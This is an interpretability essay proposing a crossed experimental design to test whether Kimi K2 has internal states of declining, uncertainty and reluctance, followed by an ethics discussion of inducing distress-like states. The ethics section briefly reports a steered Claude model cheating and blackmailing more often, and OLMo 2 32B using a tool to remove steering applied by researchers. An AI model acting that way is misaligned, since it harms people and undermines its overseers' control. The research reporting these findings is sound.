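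Incentives are another concern. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who look inside models now have to outperform methods that don't, so work survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it explains anything. One reader of the DeepMind post commented that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

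For declining, targeted tests seem the better place to start. They can show that a model contains some information and uses it, but they are weaker evidence that the state is what its name suggests, because an unknown mechanism could produce the same results. A good study therefore has to test several explanations against each other. Researchers can then trace the mechanism behind whichever one the tests don't rule out.

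### A crossed design for Kimi K2

Kimi K2 is a better subject for a first study than the larger Kimi K3. Moonshot released K2 as both a base model and an assistant, the assistant replies without writing out its reasoning, and the model has an ordinary residual stream.

No published study has used the design below. Most of the individual tests come from published work, but the crossed factors, the swapped rule, the pass marks and the cost estimate are new.

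In most existing refusal data, the declined requests are mostly harmful and the answered ones mostly harmless, so a reading that mainly tracks harm can look like a good detector of declining. Suppose a reading averages 4 on harmful requests that the model declined, 3 on harmful requests it answered, 2 on harmless requests it declined and 1 on harmless requests it answered. Data containing only the first and last groups would show a difference of 3, but not whether it came from harm or declining. If all four groups are the same size, declined requests average 3 and answered ones 2, while harmful requests average 3.5 and harmless ones 1.5, so the reading depends twice as much on harm as on declining.

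Adding a third factor, whether the model knows the answer, gives eight combinations, or cells. If H, D and U are each +1 or −1 for harmful, declined and unknown, a simple model of the reading is

reading = μ + hH + dD + uU

Here μ is the overall average, and h, d and u are the effects of the three factors. The usual comparison gives 2(h + d), so it can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of declining. Subtracting the average of the four answered cells from the average of the four declined cells gives 2d alone.

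Each prompt would contain a rule, then a question about a player, then a sentence in which the user gives a reason for asking. The rule would tell the assistant to answer questions about tennis players and decline questions about footballers, or the reverse. Every prompt would also tell the assistant to guess if it isn't sure. The two rules would contain the same words, and each sport would appear equally often under both, so word counts wouldn't distinguish the forbidden questions from the permitted ones.

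| Request | Reply | Answer | Example of a prompt | How hard to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answered | Known | Tennis allowed; birthplace of a famous tennis player, for a quiz | Easy |
| Harmless | Answered | Unknown | Tennis allowed; birthplace of an obscure tennis player, for a quiz | Moderate, since the model may admit that it doesn't know |
| Harmless | Declined | Known | Tennis forbidden; famous player, for a quiz | Easy if the model follows the rule |
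| Harmless | Declined | Unknown | Tennis forbidden; obscure player, for a quiz | Easy, but the model has two reasons to decline |
| Harmful | Answered | Known | Tennis allowed; famous player, to get past a bank's security question | Hard |
| Harmful | Answered | Unknown | Tennis allowed; obscure player, to get past a bank's security question | Hardest |
| Harmful | Declined | Known | Tennis forbidden; famous player, to get past a bank's security question | Easy, but there are two reasons to decline |
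| Harmful | Declined | Unknown | Tennis forbidden; obscure player, to get past a bank's security question | Easy, but there are three reasons to decline |

Researchers could fill the cells for harmful requests that the model answers by including milder purposes, such as cheating in a quiz with a cash prize. The declined cells would need the same mix of purposes, because otherwise the seriousness of the harm would predict whether the model declined. If the hardest cell to fill stays empty, the other seven are enough to estimate h, d and u in this simple model, but not to test whether all three factors interact.

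Researchers can find out what the model knows by asking each question on its own ten times. An answer counts as known if the model is right every time and unknown if it is wrong every time. This works even for questions the model declines in the main study. Some questions should ask for two facts about the same player, one known and one unknown, so that a familiar name doesn't reveal whether the model knows the answer.

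Researchers should use K2's actual replies to classify a prompt as declined, because K2 will sometimes break the rule. They could run each prompt ten times and use it in the main analysis only if at least nine replies agree. The remaining prompts can help test whether a reading measures a tendency to decline, because such a reading should have intermediate values on them.

The design covers two kinds of hesitation fairly well. The third factor tests for uncertainty. For reluctance, researchers can compare harmful requests that the model answered with their harmless twins:

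reluctance = log p(correct answer | harmless purpose) − log p(correct answer | harmful purpose)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the result is about 0.41. This shows only that the answer became less likely. To call it reluctance, researchers would also have to find something that suppresses the answer and show that removing it restores the probability. They may not be able to distinguish reluctance from conflict here, because the rule favours answering while the purpose favours declining.

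### The sequence of tests

Before recording anything, the researchers write down what each rival explanation of a reading predicts. If the reading tracks harm, it should be high when the model answers a harmful request and low when it declines a harmless one. If it tracks declining, it should be low in the first case and high in the second. If it tracks uncertainty, it should depend only on whether the model knows the answer. Stock phrases of refusal would produce the same pattern as declining, so only a later test can rule them out.

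The researchers also fix the results that would make them drop the claim to have found a state of declining. Reasonable choices might be:

- h or u is more than half as large as d.
- The probe's AUROC on new topics is below 0.8, or less than 0.05 above the best text-only baseline.
- Steering with the direction changes replies no more than the most effective of 20 control directions.

These thresholds are judgement calls, and their main value is that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. A pilot on a small model could help set them. Nanda and colleagues give exploratory work about two weeks before deciding whether to continue, which seems about right for a pilot.

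The study uses 10,000 prompts, or 1,250 per cell. The researchers record the activations of every layer at two points: the last token of the user's message, where harmful prompts were easiest to tell from harmless ones in smaller models, and the last token before the reply. They also save the model's probabilities for the first word of the reply and the experts that the router selected. They use about 6,000 prompts to train probes and 1,000 to choose a layer, and they don't look at the other 3,000 until the end. All prompts about the same player go into the same one of these three sets.

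The researchers train a linear probe for each factor and compare it with classifiers that see only the text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) made a similar comparison for harmful text. Detectors built from a model's individual neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing the detectors only with keyword search would have made them look better than they were.

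A good text classifier will also learn the tennis rule, so it may predict most of K2's refusals. The most informative prompts are therefore those where K2 breaks the rule. A classifier that has learned only the rule will get these wrong, but a probe that detects K2's own tendency to decline should get them right. The probe also has to predict refusals better than the first-word probabilities do.

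**New topics, reasons and languages.** The probe then has to work on questions about cookery or chemistry, and on prompts in Chinese, Spanish and Swahili. A probe that only detects English phrases such as "I can't" should do worse in Chinese. The hardest test is whether the probe detects declining for reasons that were absent from its training data, such as a missing attachment, a picture the model can't view or a dangerous request that no rule forbids. If it works in every language but only when there is a rule, it is probably detecting that the request is forbidden rather than that the model is declining.

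**Interventions.** The researchers add and ablate each direction at strengths within its natural range, and do the same with random directions and directions for unrelated concepts. Each direction should affect its own outcome more than the others. Adding the declining direction should make K2 decline more often, but it shouldn't change K2's answer to the question of whether the request could do harm. The harm direction should change that answer, and the uncertainty direction should make K2 less willing to guess.

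To rule out stock phrases, researchers also run the test in which K2 can reply only "blue" or "green". They can adapt Berg and Kaiser's second experiment by adding the declining direction only while K2 processes the question, stopping before the reply and leaving the text unchanged. If K2 then declines more often, something it stored while processing the question influences the decision.

**The model's own reports.** After each reply, the researchers ask K2 how close it came to doing the opposite. They need to word this question several ways. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change in wording alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's self-reports by an average of 1.48, while the control condition didn't change them. The shift was 1.52 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.38 in GPT-5.1. An intervention should therefore change K2's reports by more than rewording the question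 does. The researchers also repeat Ferrara's text-only control with an unsteered copy of K2.

A natural language autoencoder could provide a third description of the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. The trained autoencoders would be convenient for smaller models in the study, but K2 would probably need its own.

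Finally, the researchers repeat the whole procedure on K2's base model, a few small models and a large model from another developer. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is an obvious candidate for the large model. K2's design closely follows it, down to the number of layers, so a successful replication would show that the result doesn't depend on Moonshot's training, but not that it holds for other designs. A Gemma or OLMo model would help test that. The OLMo checkpoints that Berg and Kaiser used could also show at which stage of post-training the state appears, which two versions of K2 can't. Berg and Kaiser found an effect in Qwen3-14B but no robust one in Qwen3-32B, which is a good reason not to rely on a single model.

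### What it would cost

Storage is not a problem. At two bytes per number, recording every layer at one token takes up

61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes × 10,000 prompts ≈ 8.7 GB

Recording a second token doubles this to about 17.5 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The computing is also modest. Processing 10,000 prompts of 150 tokens each means reading 1.5 million tokens, which would take less than two minutes at the speed Goodfire reached with a version of K2. Generating replies takes longer. Ten 50-token replies to each prompt come to 5 million tokens, and testing three directions and 20 controls at four strengths on 500 prompts adds another 2.3 million.

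At an assumed 500 tokens a second, this would take about four hours. Allowing ten times as long for other languages, the base model, slow research code and failed runs gives 40 hours. K2's weights take up about a terabyte at eight bits per parameter, so the study may need 16 GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the total is about $2,000. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five, but even $10,000 is much less than the salaries of two researchers for six months. Most of their time would go into writing prompts, checking labels and making interventions work on a model spread across many GPUs.

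### What each result would show

| Result | What researchers could claim |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than the text-only baselines | Nothing about an internal state |
| It beats the baselines but fails on new topics | K2 computes something specific to these prompts |
| It also works on new topics, but interventions have no effect | Information about declining is decodable; nobody has shown that K2 uses it |
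| The reading follows harm in all eight cells | K2 represents harm, and "declining" is the wrong name |
| Steering changes the opening words but not the choice of colour | K2 has a direction for the language of refusal |
| Steering changes the choice of colour, and the probe works across topics, languages and reasons | K2 has an internal state of declining |
| The uncertainty reading follows what K2 knows, and changing it affects whether K2 guesses | K2 has an internal state of uncertainty |
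| A harmful purpose makes a known answer less likely, and removing one direction restores it | K2 has a state that resembles reluctance |
| Changing the state also changes K2's reports, although the text is the same | K2 can report the state to some extent |

A positive result would apply to K2 and the kinds of prompt in the study. Replication would extend it to other models.

Finding the state in one place would be enough to show that K2 has it. Failing to find it would show less, because the state could be somewhere the researchers didn't examine. K2 might represent declining nonlinearly, at a token they didn't record, or only after it has started its reply. An ablation might also fail because K2 has a second mechanism.

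Suppose the researchers think there is a 50% chance that K2 has a state of declining. If the study would detect a real state 60% of the time, and would wrongly report one 5% of the time when none exists, a positive result raises the chance to 92%, while a negative result lowers it only to 30%.

A negative result is more informative if researchers show what the study could have found. For example, they could add an artificial signal of known strength to the recorded activations for half the prompts and check whether the probe detects it. If it does, a negative result would let them say that K2 has no linear signal above that strength at the tokens they recorded. A failure to find declining in K2 would also be harder to blame on the method if the same procedure found harm and uncertainty in K2, or found declining in a smaller model.

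### Whether to induce distress

Most of this study doesn't require anything that resembles suffering. Steering a model to decline a question about tennis isn't obviously unpleasant, even for a being with feelings. But some researchers will want to add emotions to the design, for example to test whether distress makes K2 more likely to decline. They would have to decide whether to induce a distress-like state.

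The question became a public dispute in late September 2026, when a GitHub user built an "AI torture chamber" in which visitors could talk to small models steered towards language about pain. The project borrowed from the experiment in *The Pain Axis*. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* that critics demanded that GitHub remove it, and that some people reportedly sent its creator death threats. Cameron Berg, one of the researchers behind *The Pain Axis*, condemned the project as "gratuitously cruel" and "corrupting". As Salvaggio points out, *The Pain Axis* doesn't claim that models consciously experience pain.

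Those who favour caution argue that nobody knows whether such states are felt, and that a researcher can easily induce them thousands of times. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, created images designed to put models into extremely negative states because they needed to check that their measure of wellbeing responded. They still think such work should not be scaled up by default. Deception is a wider concern, because many standard safety tests mislead a model about its situation. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* cites researchers who argue that this would be ethically troubling if models had interests.

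The opposing view is that there is nobody to harm. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems do not feel, experience or suffer. He also considers concern for their welfare dangerous, because a system trained to believe that it might be conscious and have rights could be impossible to control. Someone who accepts this might add that refusing to study distress-like states is itself risky, since steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat and blackmail more often, and developers need to know about such effects.

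Experiments can't yet settle this disagreement. In one of Berg and Kaiser's tests, OLMo 2 32B could use a tool to remove steering. It removed negative steering more often as the steering got stronger, and more often than it removed steering in random directions. This resembles the evidence from hermit crabs, but it is open to the objection that the model learned its behaviour from human text.

The two sides disagree less about what a researcher should do than about what models are. Suleyman mainly argues against training models to think they may be conscious, and limiting the number of distress trials does not do that. Such a limit also takes little effort. A researcher can work out in advance how many trials the question needs, use the weakest steering that has a measurable effect, try calm or joy first, and stop when the result is clear. A tool that lets the model end the session would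 also be easy to add. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that some models already build such tools into experiments on other models, Claude Opus 4.8 most often. In a study of distress, however, an exit would change the data, because only the sessions the model had not chosen to leave would continue.
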